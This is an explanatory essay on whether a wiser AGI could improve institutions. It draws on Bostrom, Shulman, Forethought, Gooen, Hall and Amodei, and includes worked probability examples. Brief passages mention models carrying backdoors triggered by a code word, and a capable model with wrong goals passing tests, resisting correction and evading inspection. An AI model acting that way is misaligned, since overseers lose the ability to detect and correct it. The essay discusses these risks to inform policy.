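# Could artificial general intelligence be wiser than people and improve institutions? The arguments, the evidence and public opinion

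## What is hoped for from a wiser AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people hope that it will also be wiser, with better judgement than the average person, and that societies able to draw on this judgement will decide, cooperate and govern better. Others expect that its goals will be wrong, or that either a few people or nobody will control it. Researchers can test parts of this dispute on today's AI models, but other parts concern systems that nobody has built yet.

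### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ mostly in how much of human ability they cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, extends this to all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

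Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend it to pursue. If the system acquires different goals, those goals are misaligned. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a different usage among researchers, in which a system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. A system that flawlessly helped a corrupt minister would count as aligned in this sense. Whose intentions count matters a great deal to anyone who hopes for better government, but the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not specify whether they are those of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole.

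An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which people decide and act together, such as a court, a parliament, an agency or a market.

As of December 2026, AI is very strong at some hard tasks but still unreliable at some easy ones. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, a model from Anthropic (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Yet *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found lapses when it tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many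 mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get a question and three close variants right on four tries each. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but the study didn't measure whether they would stay right over repeated tries. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores describe weak spots more than ordinary performance.

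### From Good to Bostrom

The hope is much older than current AI systems. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good opened an article by declaring that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He meant a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that much of the later argument is about.

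The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the idea to ethics, arguing in 2003 that if reasoning and evidence can answer moral questions, a superintelligence should answer them more reliably than human thinkers do. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that it would be a mistake to write today's values permanently into a very powerful machine, because past generations held moral views that now look badly wrong and the present one is presumably wrong about something too. He thought it would be better to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, as in the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition. Bostrom added that people should defer to a superintelligence, when they can, on questions where it is better placed to know the truth. The same book is also the best-known statement of the fear of superintelligence,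 because Bostrom argued there that such a machine could have almost any goal.

### How wisdom differs from intelligence

Good and Bostrom wrote mainly about intelligence, which Casper and colleagues define as the ability to accomplish goals, so even a swindler can be highly intelligent. Wisdom is the ability to handle problems that calculation cannot settle, by knowing the limits of one's knowledge, weighing perspectives and balancing interests. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, gives the account of wisdom that bears most directly on machines. It argues from the psychology of human wisdom and reports no experiment of its own. Samuel Johnson, its lead author, puts the argument more bluntly in the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, saying that nobody would give a toddler the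 nuclear codes, even if the toddler were the smartest person in the world.

In this account, wisdom exists because many problems are intractable, meaning that analytic methods such as optimisation do not work on them. Values can conflict with no common scale to measure them on. A choice can change the preferences of the person who makes it, as becoming a parent may. Sometimes nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. Tiny initial differences can determine the outcome, the underlying process can change over time, or the situation can be far outside anyone's experience. Other problems have a best answer that could be calculated in principle, but only with an infeasible amount of computing.

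More computing power directly solves only one problem on this list, the shortage of computing power. A superintelligence could know far more than any planner about a proposed dam, and it might find a better site. If it did not, somebody would still have to decide how much electricity justifies flooding a village, which more data would not settle.

People cope with intractable problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, methods that work on the problem itself. Some are heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a few pieces of information. Others are stories about what causes what, which people use to imagine how a situation will unfold, or formal procedures such as a risk score. People have too many of these strategies, and they conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice. So a wise person also needs metacognition,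 or thinking about one's own thinking, to find the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result makes sense.

The article puts perspectival metacognition at the centre of wisdom. This is the part of metacognition that involves handling different points of view, including one's own. It covers intellectual humility, seeking out other perspectives, balancing the interests behind them, imagining several ways events could go, noticing what is special about a situation, and deferring to people who know better.

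Their example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she does not understand. Her available strategies are her trained judgement and the algorithms that cardiologists use to score risk. She also has two rules that now conflict, "trust your judgement" and "trust knowledgeable experts". She then proceeds in four steps.

1. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms, so her usual strategies do not fit the case. This is intellectual humility.
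2. She consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. This is perspective seeking.
3. She considers whether something unusual about this patient limits how far the colleague's expertise applies. This is context adaptability.
4. She adopts his view. This is epistemic deference.

None of these steps required her to know more cardiology. An equally knowledgeable doctor who skipped the first step would never have reached the others. She is the better cardiologist, but she defers to the lesser one because he knows the patient. Bostrom advised people to defer to a superintelligence, but a *wise* superintelligence would sometimes have to defer to people, such as a nurse or a village clerk who knows something about the case that it does not.

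Johnson and colleagues think current AI is weakest at perspectival metacognition. One of their examples is that models make up an answer when they should admit they don't know.

A good con artist has several of these skills, such as knowing what he does not know about his victim and seeing the world through the victim's eyes. Most psychological models of wisdom therefore add concern for others and for the common good as a central component. In Balance Theory, for example, wise people use their knowledge for the common good by balancing their own interests against those of others and of society, over both the short and the long term. Johnson and colleagues suggest that skill and concern might go together because putting the common good first is often the most effective course, even for selfish people, when people deal with each other repeatedly or have reputations at stake. They also cite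 evidence that people who reason wisely are more oriented toward the common good, and suggest that wise AI would "perhaps" be so too.

The "perhaps" is warranted because the explanation depends on needing other people's cooperation, which a sufficiently powerful AI might not need. The definition of wisdom also matters. If wisdom includes good goals by definition, a wise AI has good goals, but that doesn't help us work out whether anyone can build one. If wisdom means only the reasoning skills, a wise AI could still have bad goals. The argument over misaligned goals depends on this distinction, so it is safer to assess good judgement and good goals separately.

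### Wiser than whom?

"Wiser than average humans" is a hard standard to define. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contains the objection that "human-level" has no clear reference point, since people differ so much in education, culture and the tools they can use. Wisdom is even harder to use as a standard because it also varies within each person. Johnson and colleagues stress that most people have moments of both wisdom and folly.

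The easiest standard for a wiser AI to meet is the judgment of a typical adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets its standard for AGI a little higher, at a well-educated adult, though explicitly not at the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed. Wisdom is not one of them, so a system could score 100% and count as AGI without being tested for wisdom. An AI with better judgment than a typical adult would be a real help to someone who has no one sensible to ask, but it might add little to a finance ministry.

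A harder comparison is with an expert in their own field, such as a judge on sentencing or Daphne on hearts. A well-run group is a harder comparison still. People rely on others for much of their thinking, including institutions that produce knowledge, and governments and markets at their best turn conflicting interests to some useful purpose. An appeal court, for example, hears both sides, has several judges, and publishes reasons that other lawyers can challenge. To be a better replacement for such a body, an AI would have to outperform the whole system, not just one of its members.

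But an AI could improve an institution without outperforming anyone in it. Daphne's junior colleague is a worse cardiologist than she is, and she is still better off for having asked him. Many real institutions are not well run, so the standard an AI has to meet is lower still. People often switch between these standards when they make claims about AI and government, but evidence that an AI meets the easiest one is not evidence that it meets the hardest.

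Johnson and colleagues list among their open questions whether AI wisdom might exceed human wisdom and, if so, how humans could tell. Software could check every line of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no existing program can check whether a pension reform was wise, and people may disagree about it decades later.

### Four conditions

Even an AI whose judgement beat everyone's would not improve institutions by that fact alone. The hope requires good judgement, good goals, uptake by people and institutions, and control that a few people have not captured. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of these has an 80% chance of holding *given that the ones before it hold*. The chance of all four is then

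P(judgement) × P(goals, given judgement) × P(uptake, given both) × P(control, given all three) = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Someone who is fairly confident in each step should therefore think it somewhat less likely than not that all of them hold. Confidence of 90% in each step gives 66% overall, and it takes about 84% in each step to reach even odds.

| Condition | What has to be true | Chance that it is the first in the list to fail, at 80% each |
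|---|---|---|
| Judgement | The AI handles hard problems better than the people or groups it would help | 20% |
| Goals | The AI uses that judgement for ends that people intend and that serve the common good | 16% |
| Uptake | People and institutions listen to it and act on what they hear | 13% |
| Control | No small group captures the AI and turns it to its own ends | 10% |

A good objection to sums like this is that almost any claim looks unlikely once it is split into enough stages. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks it happens because people forget to update their estimates for later stages on the assumption that the earlier ones went well, are reluctant to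 write down a figure like 97%, and overlook routes to the same outcome that skip a stage.

The first of these habits could easily distort the figures here. An AI with good judgement and good goals would presumably explain itself well and resist helping a would-be dictator, so the chances for uptake and control might each be far higher than 80%. With 80% for judgement and 95% for each of the other three, the total rises to 69%. The dependence can also lower the total, because the more a society relies on an AI, the more someone gains by capturing it. If control has only a 50% chance once the other three conditions hold, the total drops to 26%. The multiplication is useful mainly because people who use it have to say which step they doubt.

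Not all of the remaining 59% of cases would be disasters. If only uptake fails, people ignore the AI's good advice and things go on much as before. The failures that could leave people far worse off are those of goals or control, which come first in about 26% of cases in the table. The conditions can also be partly met. A city that takes an AI's advice on flood defences but ignores it on schools may still end up with better flood defences.

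## The argument that wise AI could improve public decisions

Governing consists largely of cognitive tasks. Civil servants draft rules, scientists estimate risks, journalists check what ministers tell them, and voters try to work out whom to blame. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed forecasts of a world with superhuman AI, made this point in a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and runs a podcast. He argued that AI makes the most difference to cognitive tasks, so government should change a great deal if excellent thinking becomes very cheap.

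He expects the largest improvement, compared with how well people do now, on questions usually treated as matters of opinion. Engineers eventually find out whether their machine works, but nobody finds out as clearly what a rival government intended or whether a reform caused a boom, so people tend to believe the answer that suits them. If the best estimate is that a policy has a 70% chance of working, its supporters behave as if the chance were 100%, its opponents behave as if it were 0%, and hardly anyone acts on 70%. An adviser that reliably gave the 70% estimate would be useful, even though such policies would fail three times in ten.

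Shulman thinks AI can get better at these questions because some people already forecast much better than others, which means that better answers exist. But a model that can learn from what happened to a million different workers has only a few recessions to study, because the world has had only one economic history. He is sure that a brilliant and unbiased AI would do much better than today's macroeconomic forecasters, though not as well as it would if it could study billions of planets.

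Forecasting is still only part of wisdom, since no forecast of a lockdown's effects can settle how many jobs a life is worth.

### COVID-19 with a trusted adviser

Shulman gives his own account of what went wrong with COVID-19, starting years before the outbreak. The 1918 flu had killed tens of millions of people, and the SARS and MERS outbreaks had shown that coronaviruses were a likely source of the next pandemic. He estimates that COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion of damage. Even a 1% chance per year of such a pandemic, as an illustration, means an expected loss of $100 billion a year, and he thinks spending on that scale would have been worthwhile. In his view, spending hundreds of billions over a decade on measures such as flexible sensors and a global surveillance network would probably have prevented the pandemic. An AI adviser with a good record could have shown finance ministries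 the expected-loss calculation at every budget.

In Wuhan, the officials who first heard of the new disease may have held the news back because a panic could have hurt their careers. Shulman imagines that both the leadership in Beijing and the local officials had AI advisers. The leadership's AI would have read the hospital reports and newspapers, noticed the outbreak, and forecast how likely it was to cost trillions and damage the party. A local official's AI would have recommended the sensible course for the country as a whole. Following that advice would also have protected the official, since nobody could easily have punished him for taking approved advice. With earlier notice, governments could have stopped outgoing flights and asked whether their contact tracing could contain the virus and, if not, what to change.

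The United States then lost weeks over testing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, botched and delayed its own test, and other laboratories were not allowed to use theirs. Shulman blames the CDC for both problems, though the second came largely from Food and Drug Administration rules. An adviser trusted by the White House could have forecast how the delay would affect the president's chances of re-election, and recommended overruling the objections to get a working test out.

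Vaccine purchasing went better, but Shulman thinks governments still spent far too little. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for mass production before trials had finished, was large by past standards. He thinks the US should have spent at least ten times as much, because getting vaccines even slightly sooner saved lives and shortened lockdowns. European governments haggled over prices and got less vaccine early, which he reckons cost them $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

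He also argues that the vaccines could have come months earlier with challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election but could not see which parts of the system were causing the delays. An adviser could have listed the delays in advance, such as the quibbling over which version of the virus to give the volunteers, or a commission that would go home for the weekend when it could have decided three days sooner. It could also have identified which regulation to cancel and which person to replace.

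At each of these stages the advice appeals to somebody's self-interest, whether that is a party's reputation, an official's job or a president's re-election. This makes the argument stronger, because it doesn't need leaders to become better people. (It also means that the same adviser could help a leader who wants to stay in office for good, which is part of the argument about concentrated control.)

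Hindsight makes the example look easier than it was. Shulman picked decisions where he now thinks the right answer is clear, but an adviser in January 2020 would have had to tell this outbreak apart from many that came to nothing. Some experts also held the right views at the time. Shulman acknowledges that the people who best understood the science of vaccines were the most likely to think development could go much faster than before. An AI adviser would therefore have to add something besides knowledge, and Shulman thinks it would add trust and staff. He argues that a president with AI could follow up every delay in every agency, which no president has had enough loyal experts to do.

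### How public advice shifts blame

Officials often avoid the best decision because of how the blame would fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health minister can order a vaccine for $1 billion before anyone knows whether it works. It has a 40% chance of working, and if it does, the early order is worth $20 billion to the country. On average the order gains

0.4 × $20 billion − $1 billion = $7 billion.

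A cautious minister orders nothing, because she weighs the blame she would face as well as the country's interests. If she orders the vaccine, there is a 60% chance that it fails and the newspapers ask where the billion went. If she doesn't, the country may lose far more, but the loss is hard to see and nobody can show that it was her fault.

Shulman proposes making the advice public. He imagines an AI called HonestGPT, whose estimates are public and known to be the best available. If the minister follows its advice and the vaccine fails, she can cite that advice in her defence. If she ignores it and people die waiting, voters can see that she rejected it. Caution is therefore no longer the safe choice for her career.

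Shulman thinks that if even 5% of voters took such assessments seriously and switched parties because of them, the political effect would be enormous. Leaders could start relying on AI advice sooner than voters, since they can use systems that their own allies have built or audited. But the mechanism works just as well when the advice is wrong, a problem Shulman says little about. A minister who privately doubts the forecast, perhaps with good reason, would take a personal risk by acting on the doubt.

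### Why rivals might trust the same answer

A voter who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has reason to doubt the answer, because OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Shulman proposes that rivals build or check their own systems. For example, computer scientists on the left and on the right could each train a model purely to predict events correctly, then use interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to find out what it represents as true. If he is right, both groups will get the same answers to factual questions, much as geologists of every religion agree on plate tectonics. Voters who don't understand the technology could still see that political opponents had reached the same answers.

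He also wants rules of reasoning that make cheating hard, and he takes his example from science. By his account, only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before the results are known, so researchers have much less reason to manipulate the data. Studies published this way seem to hold up about as often as they should. Researchers could look for similar rules for AI by training a model to deceive and testing which rules stop it. Rules that stop a model that is very good at deceiving should also stop ordinary propaganda.

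Checking claims would then be easy enough to do everywhere. A watchdog could test a billion of them, and a politician who misreported the honest systems' findings would look foolish, because the error would be as obvious as a mistake in arithmetic.

Checking an AI's advice is hardest early on, when the advice would be most valuable. If one country is well ahead in AI, the others cannot build an equally good model to check its claims, and the leader won't want to hand its model over. Shulman suggests that the weaker side could use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger one, because it is often easier to check an argument than to find it. He thinks this would solve only part of the problem. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding, but he expects it to end up either much better or much worse than today, because AI can also make convincing falsehoods easier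 to produce.

### Building the tools before the dangers

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to work out what people should build to get the kind of good advice Shulman describes, and when. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sorts the useful tools into three clusters. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, help people find out what is true or likely. Coordination tools help groups reach, verify and keep agreements. The third cluster deals with particular dangers, for example by automating AI safety research or screening for pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

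One objection is that companies will build anything useful anyway. Forethought largely accepts this, and does not expect anyone to bring an important tool forward by decades. The possible gain may be only weeks or months for a commercially attractive product, but could be many months or even years for a neglected one. The argument for speeding up such tools is that the order in which abilities arrive matters. If AI could help an amateur design a dangerous virus in month 24, and a good screening system would by default be ready in month 27, the world would be exposed for three months. Finishing the screening system four months sooner would remove that gap, although the same four months might hardly matter for a tool that didn't need to arrive before a particular danger.

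Developers can gain those months by collecting the data a tool needs and writing tests that measure its performance. They can also build software around existing models so that the tool works as soon as the underlying AI is good enough. They can persuade AI companies and governments to reserve computing power for it, or fix mundane problems such as a bad interface. Developers can do most of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous ability usually requires many parties to agree.

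Forethought thinks that around 30% of the people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should already be doing this. 80,000 Hours is more cautious: Zershaaneh, summarising its guide to the field, writes that a few hundred thoughtful people would be about right for now, because the area is immature and nobody is sure which work will help. The guide also warns that the tools might have been developed anyway, and that work on them could speed up the development of more dangerous abilities. The second risk is a problem for the whole programme, because a system that forecasts and negotiates very well is close to being a generally powerful AI.

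### Three tools as working systems

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) gathers about twenty proposals for such tools. The proposals are designs and early prototypes, so they can show that a mechanism is coherent but not that it improves decisions.

One of them, reliability tracking, would give any public figure a record that readers can look up. As Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) lays it out, the system would work like this:

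1. It collects the person's past public statements.
2. It picks out specific, dated claims and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises.
3. It compares the facts with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the person then did.
4. It gives a separate rating for each type of claim, with the method open to inspection.

A reader might learn that a transport minister is accurate about budgets but always promises railways too early. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if thousands of readers share the result. Vague claims are hard to score, so Forethought suggests averaging over their plausible meanings. Pundits could also game the ratings by saying only dull things or deleting their mistakes, so the tracker would reward interesting claims and record deletions.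 The social problems look harder, because the least reliable people have the most reason to attack the tracker, sue its makers or set up another that gives them better ratings.

If enough people used it, the larger effect would be on what public figures choose to say. Forethought compares honesty to corruption, since high and low levels can each sustain themselves. Where most people lie, liars face little penalty and honest people lose out, but where most people are honest, a lie stands out and is worth somebody's time to expose. Easy checking might move a society from the first situation to the second.

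Automated negotiation is meant for groups that could strike a good deal but lack the time or openness to find it. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system where each side has an AI delegate that reads the relevant documents and questions the people it represents until it understands what they want. The delegates talk through a neutral AI mediator, which can hear confidential information from both sides without passing it on. The mediator looks for a deal both would accept and sends it back for approval.

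Two towns might bargain over a water right that the seller would give up for anything above $40 million and the buyer would pay up to $60 million for. If both tell a mediator the truth and it splits the difference, the price is $50 million. If the buyer instead claims that its limit is $44 million, the price falls to $42 million and the buyer saves $8 million. But if it claims $39 million, there is no deal, and the towns together miss out on a gain of $20 million. Forethought concedes that, according to mathematical results, no mediator can entirely remove the temptation to lie and still find most of the good deals. The aim is a system in which lying seldom helps and nobody can easily tell when it would. High-stakes bargaining would also need better security than exists now, and delegates that serve people's real interests instead of flattering them.

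Some agreements fail because neither side can tell whether the other is keeping its word. Forethought proposes confidential verification for these cases. Two organisations hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor reads all of one side's records, asks for anything that seems missing, and reports to both sides its answers and how confident it is that nobody misled it. Its operators then delete the records. An AI company could in principle prove to a competitor that it was respecting a shared safety limit without revealing how its models work. This is one of the hardest designs to implement, because both parties must be sure the auditor is neutral and leaks nothing, which may require special hardware. Forethought suggests starting with financial audits and supply chains.

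A related design would let an oversight body use AI to compare an institution's public statements with its internal records. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, where faults in the Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. An AI with access to the internal records might have flagged the mismatch between fault reports and public statements years earlier. An inquiry could do the same, but inquiries are slow and expensive, and they usually come after the damage. Forethought acknowledges that the confidentiality coordination tools offer to honest parties making a deal would also help price-fixers and coup plotters.

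### What "infrastructure" means here

People who hope that AI will improve society's infrastructure may mean a less familiar kind, made up of shared systems for checking facts and agreements. Other activities would depend on these systems. For example, with what Forethought calls provenance tracing, a reader could select a claim in a news article and follow it through each citation to the original data, with a note on how solid each link is. Most people would never look at these records, but they could benefit from other software that uses them, just as they get better forecasts from weather satellites without seeing the satellite data.

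Infrastructure can also mean physical systems such as water, power, transport, and the supply chains that carry medicine. Here AI could forecast demand, find faults before they cause failures, and compare many more designs than a planning office has time for. The public can also judge the results more easily than those of foreign policy, because people can see whether a pump works. Mathematical models already help to run campaigns against diseases such as polio. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could plan these campaigns better and greatly improve the distribution of treatments (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024). But even if AI finds the right place for a bridge, building it still takes land, permits and concrete, and disputes between agencies and landowners hold up many projects. That is one reason why tools for reaching agreements could matter for physical infrastructure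 too.

### Overseeing the people in charge

Better advice is of little use if the person who receives it is corrupt. In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, Ozzie Gooen argues that AI could hold leaders to standards of honesty that no purely human organisation can reach. He asks how anyone could make it 99.99% certain that a team of 20 people never takes a bribe or deliberately deceives. If each of them is 99% reliable and they act independently, the chance that all 20 stay honest is

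0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

For the whole team to reach 99.99%, each member would have to be about 99.9995% reliable, which is unrealistic for people. A monitoring system could reach the same level with the original 20 people if it caught 99.95% of their lapses. That is also very demanding, and the calculation assumes that clever officials are no more likely than clumsy ones to get past the monitor. Gooen expects humans and AI to fail in different ways, so that few tricks would defeat both.

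AI might also help oversee the people who oversee others. Few leaders would let another person watch them all day, but they might accept a limited AI that read everything and revealed only serious misconduct. Human evaluators would test the AI without seeing the private material. Gooen would start with AI companies. Regulators would set strict standards of honesty that a company had to meet before developing more powerful systems. The company would build oversight tools to meet them, regulators and auditors would adopt the best of these tools, and the standards could then rise again.

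He considers the objection that putting AI into government brings an AI takeover closer. He answers that a system that only flags problems has no executive power to abuse, and that it could make institutions harder for a more dangerous AI to subvert. He is less persuasive on overconfidence, the risk that people may stop paying attention once they believe a machine is watching. His response is mainly to propose clear communication and say he is optimistic. The essay reports no trial of such a system, so the 99.99% figure is only a target.

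### Three layers of political superintelligence

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, has tried out some of these ideas. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see reality more clearly, understand trade-offs and act more effectively. He does not expect these tools to end conflicts over values. He compares them to the printing press, which made information easier to get and so changed what people could demand of their rulers, though after about two centuries of upheaval.

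Hall divides the task into three layers. The information layer would make voters and governments better informed. He cites Snyder and Strömberg's finding that where American newspapers covered politics more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less by party, and their legislators worked harder. If newspapers can do that, a personal AI analyst might do more. But current models can also mislead voters. Hall's group found that in Japan, models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they had access to plenty of material on the party's website but very little from established newspapers.

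In the representation layer, each citizen would have an AI delegate. It could follow school board meetings, claim benefits its owner had overlooked, track what elected representatives do between elections, and suggest how to vote. Some of this is assistance, in which AI informs people who then decide, but letting the delegate cast the vote is delegation, in which AI decides for them. Hall's experiments show why that step is risky. AI agents that he gave repetitive, grinding work became more likely to express grievances in Marxist terms, so a delegate's politics could drift from its owner's. In another experiment, AI matched professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could flip its answer. The delegate also runs on a company's model, so it might not press a complaint against that company very hard.

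The governance layer concerns who writes the rules for these AI systems. Hall regards the AI companies' published principles as serious work, but he points out that each company writes, interprets and enforces its own and can change them at any time. He wants something closer to a constitutional convention, with outside bodies that can check the companies. AI agents do not seem good at writing constitutions on their own. When Hall asked a group of them to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and they achieved almost nothing of substance. He treats all of these as design problems to work on in settings where mistakes do little harm. Hall discloses that he advises Meta and the investment firm a16z crypto, which have a stake in how people see such technology.

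### Amodei on courts, services and who decides

Amodei has an even larger stake, since Anthropic sells the kind of AI he writes about, but he is less hopeful about government than about medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favour democracy or peace, because it can help either side in a conflict and is very useful for propaganda and surveillance. He thinks democracies would have to work to make AI favour them.

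His most original suggestion is to use AI in the legal system. Legal systems are meant to be impartial, but they depend on vague standards, such as "cruel and unusual punishment", that biased humans have to interpret. Ordinary software is consistent but can't interpret such phrases. Amodei argues that AI is the first technology able to make broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable way. He would use it to assist judges, not replace them, and to watch for violations of basic rights by courts and police. He also imagines an AI dedicated to getting people everything the government legally owes them and explaining the rules they have to follow. This is probably his most practical idea, because the law already settles what people should get, so nobody has to agree about contested values. He calls these ideas "somewhat vague" and accepts that they may be utopian.

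His later essays dwell more on the dangers. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes an AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", that could advise a country on diplomacy, war and economic policy. He writes that democracies could legitimately use one to defend themselves, but that anyone who had one could also use it to seize power. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) adds that AI can be transformed in the several years the US Congress may need to pass a law. This slowness is a reason to give governments better tools, but also to doubt that they will adopt them in time.

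Arguing that AI could improve public decisions is different from wanting AI to rule. In November 2026, Amodei called AI-led governance a "terrible idea", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. He was responding to an Axios report that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand certain decisions to superintelligent systems. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) quotes his reply that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI, and objects that nobody voted for the project of building machines to replace people.

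### Whether AI is easier to correct than an institution

Many of these proposals rest on the idea that an AI's motives may be easier to inspect and repair than those of a human organisation. Suppose a health ministry rewards hospitals for short stays, and hospitals begin sending patients home too early. Everyone may know about the problem, but budgets and careers now depend on keeping stays short, and a reformer can't inspect the ministry's motives directly or run it again with a different rule.

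Engineers can study the training that produced an AI system and use interpretability to look for hidden biases, which Amodei notes is impossible with a human judge. They can also give the system the same benefits application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name. This test wouldn't work on a human official, who would remember the first application. When engineers find a fault, they can correct every copy of the system at once, without retraining thousands of staff or waiting for them to retire. An AI also has no pension to protect, though its training may have given it a similar self-interest.

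The argument assumes that inspecting a model will reveal any hidden problems. Shulman himself says that engineers would currently struggle to rule out a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes a model switch loyalties when it encounters a certain code word. The argument also assumes that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well when used in government, and that it will not resist correction. A capable system with the wrong goals could have reasons to pass the tests while keeping those goals, a possibility central to the argument from misaligned goals.

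Being able to change every copy of a model at once is a risk as well as an advantage, because a bad update would spread as fast as a good one. A single model used in every courtroom would also make the same mistake in every case. Human judges have different prejudices, so some cancel out and appeal courts with other prejudices correct some of the rest.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a fault. The company or ministry that trains the AI has its own targets, budgets and staff careers to protect, and it can build those interests into the system it is supposed to be correcting. If the health ministry in the example trains its new AI to shorten hospital stays, the AI will send patients home early too, probably more efficiently.

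## Why good advice may not lead to good decisions

Even if the health ministry avoids this mistake and its AI has both good judgement and good goals, the AI's advice could still fail to improve decisions. Everybody who follows the advice may make the same mistakes, people who profit from a bad policy may keep it anyway, and the public may have no way to tell that the advice is good. The AI may also have no right to make the decision, even if its advice is always correct.

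### Shared errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a theorem about juries that is still at the centre of the argument that democracies make good decisions. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance is

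P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Three voters who are each right 55% of the time reach a correct majority about 57% of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 84% of the time, because many of their errors cancel out.

Now give all 101 voters the same AI adviser, which is right 75% of the time. If they all copy it, each voter improves from 55% to 75%, but the group gets worse, falling from 84% to 75%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a model for the cases in between, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise votes independently. With the same numbers, it gives these results:

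| How the 101 voters decide | Chance that one voter is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All use their own judgement | 55% | 84% |
| Each has a 5% chance of copying the adviser | 56% | 87% |
| Each has a 20% chance of copying it | 59% | 78% |
| All copy it | 75% | 75% |
| All are as good as the adviser, but independent | 75% | over 99.9999% |

A little copying helps, because it changes close votes from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. With more copying, the adviser's errors determine the result. The last row shows how much a group could gain if AI improved each member's thinking without making them all think alike, though people who learn from one teacher will probably share some of its errors.

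One reply is that the adviser may be better than the group. If it is right more than 84% of the time, copying it beats the independent vote. Real voters are also far from independent, since they read the same newspapers and hear the same misleading witnesses, so their majority is right less than 84% of the time. According to the encyclopedia, in a more realistic version of the theorem, even an enormous group can't do better than its evidence. If the evidence misleads most people on one question in five, a majority of ten million voters will still get that fifth wrong. Adding voters can't raise this limit, but an AI that finds better evidence could.

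Another reply is to consult several AI models, but this helps less than it seems to. Researchers measure how far errors go together with a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that rise and fall together exactly. If *k* advisers have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

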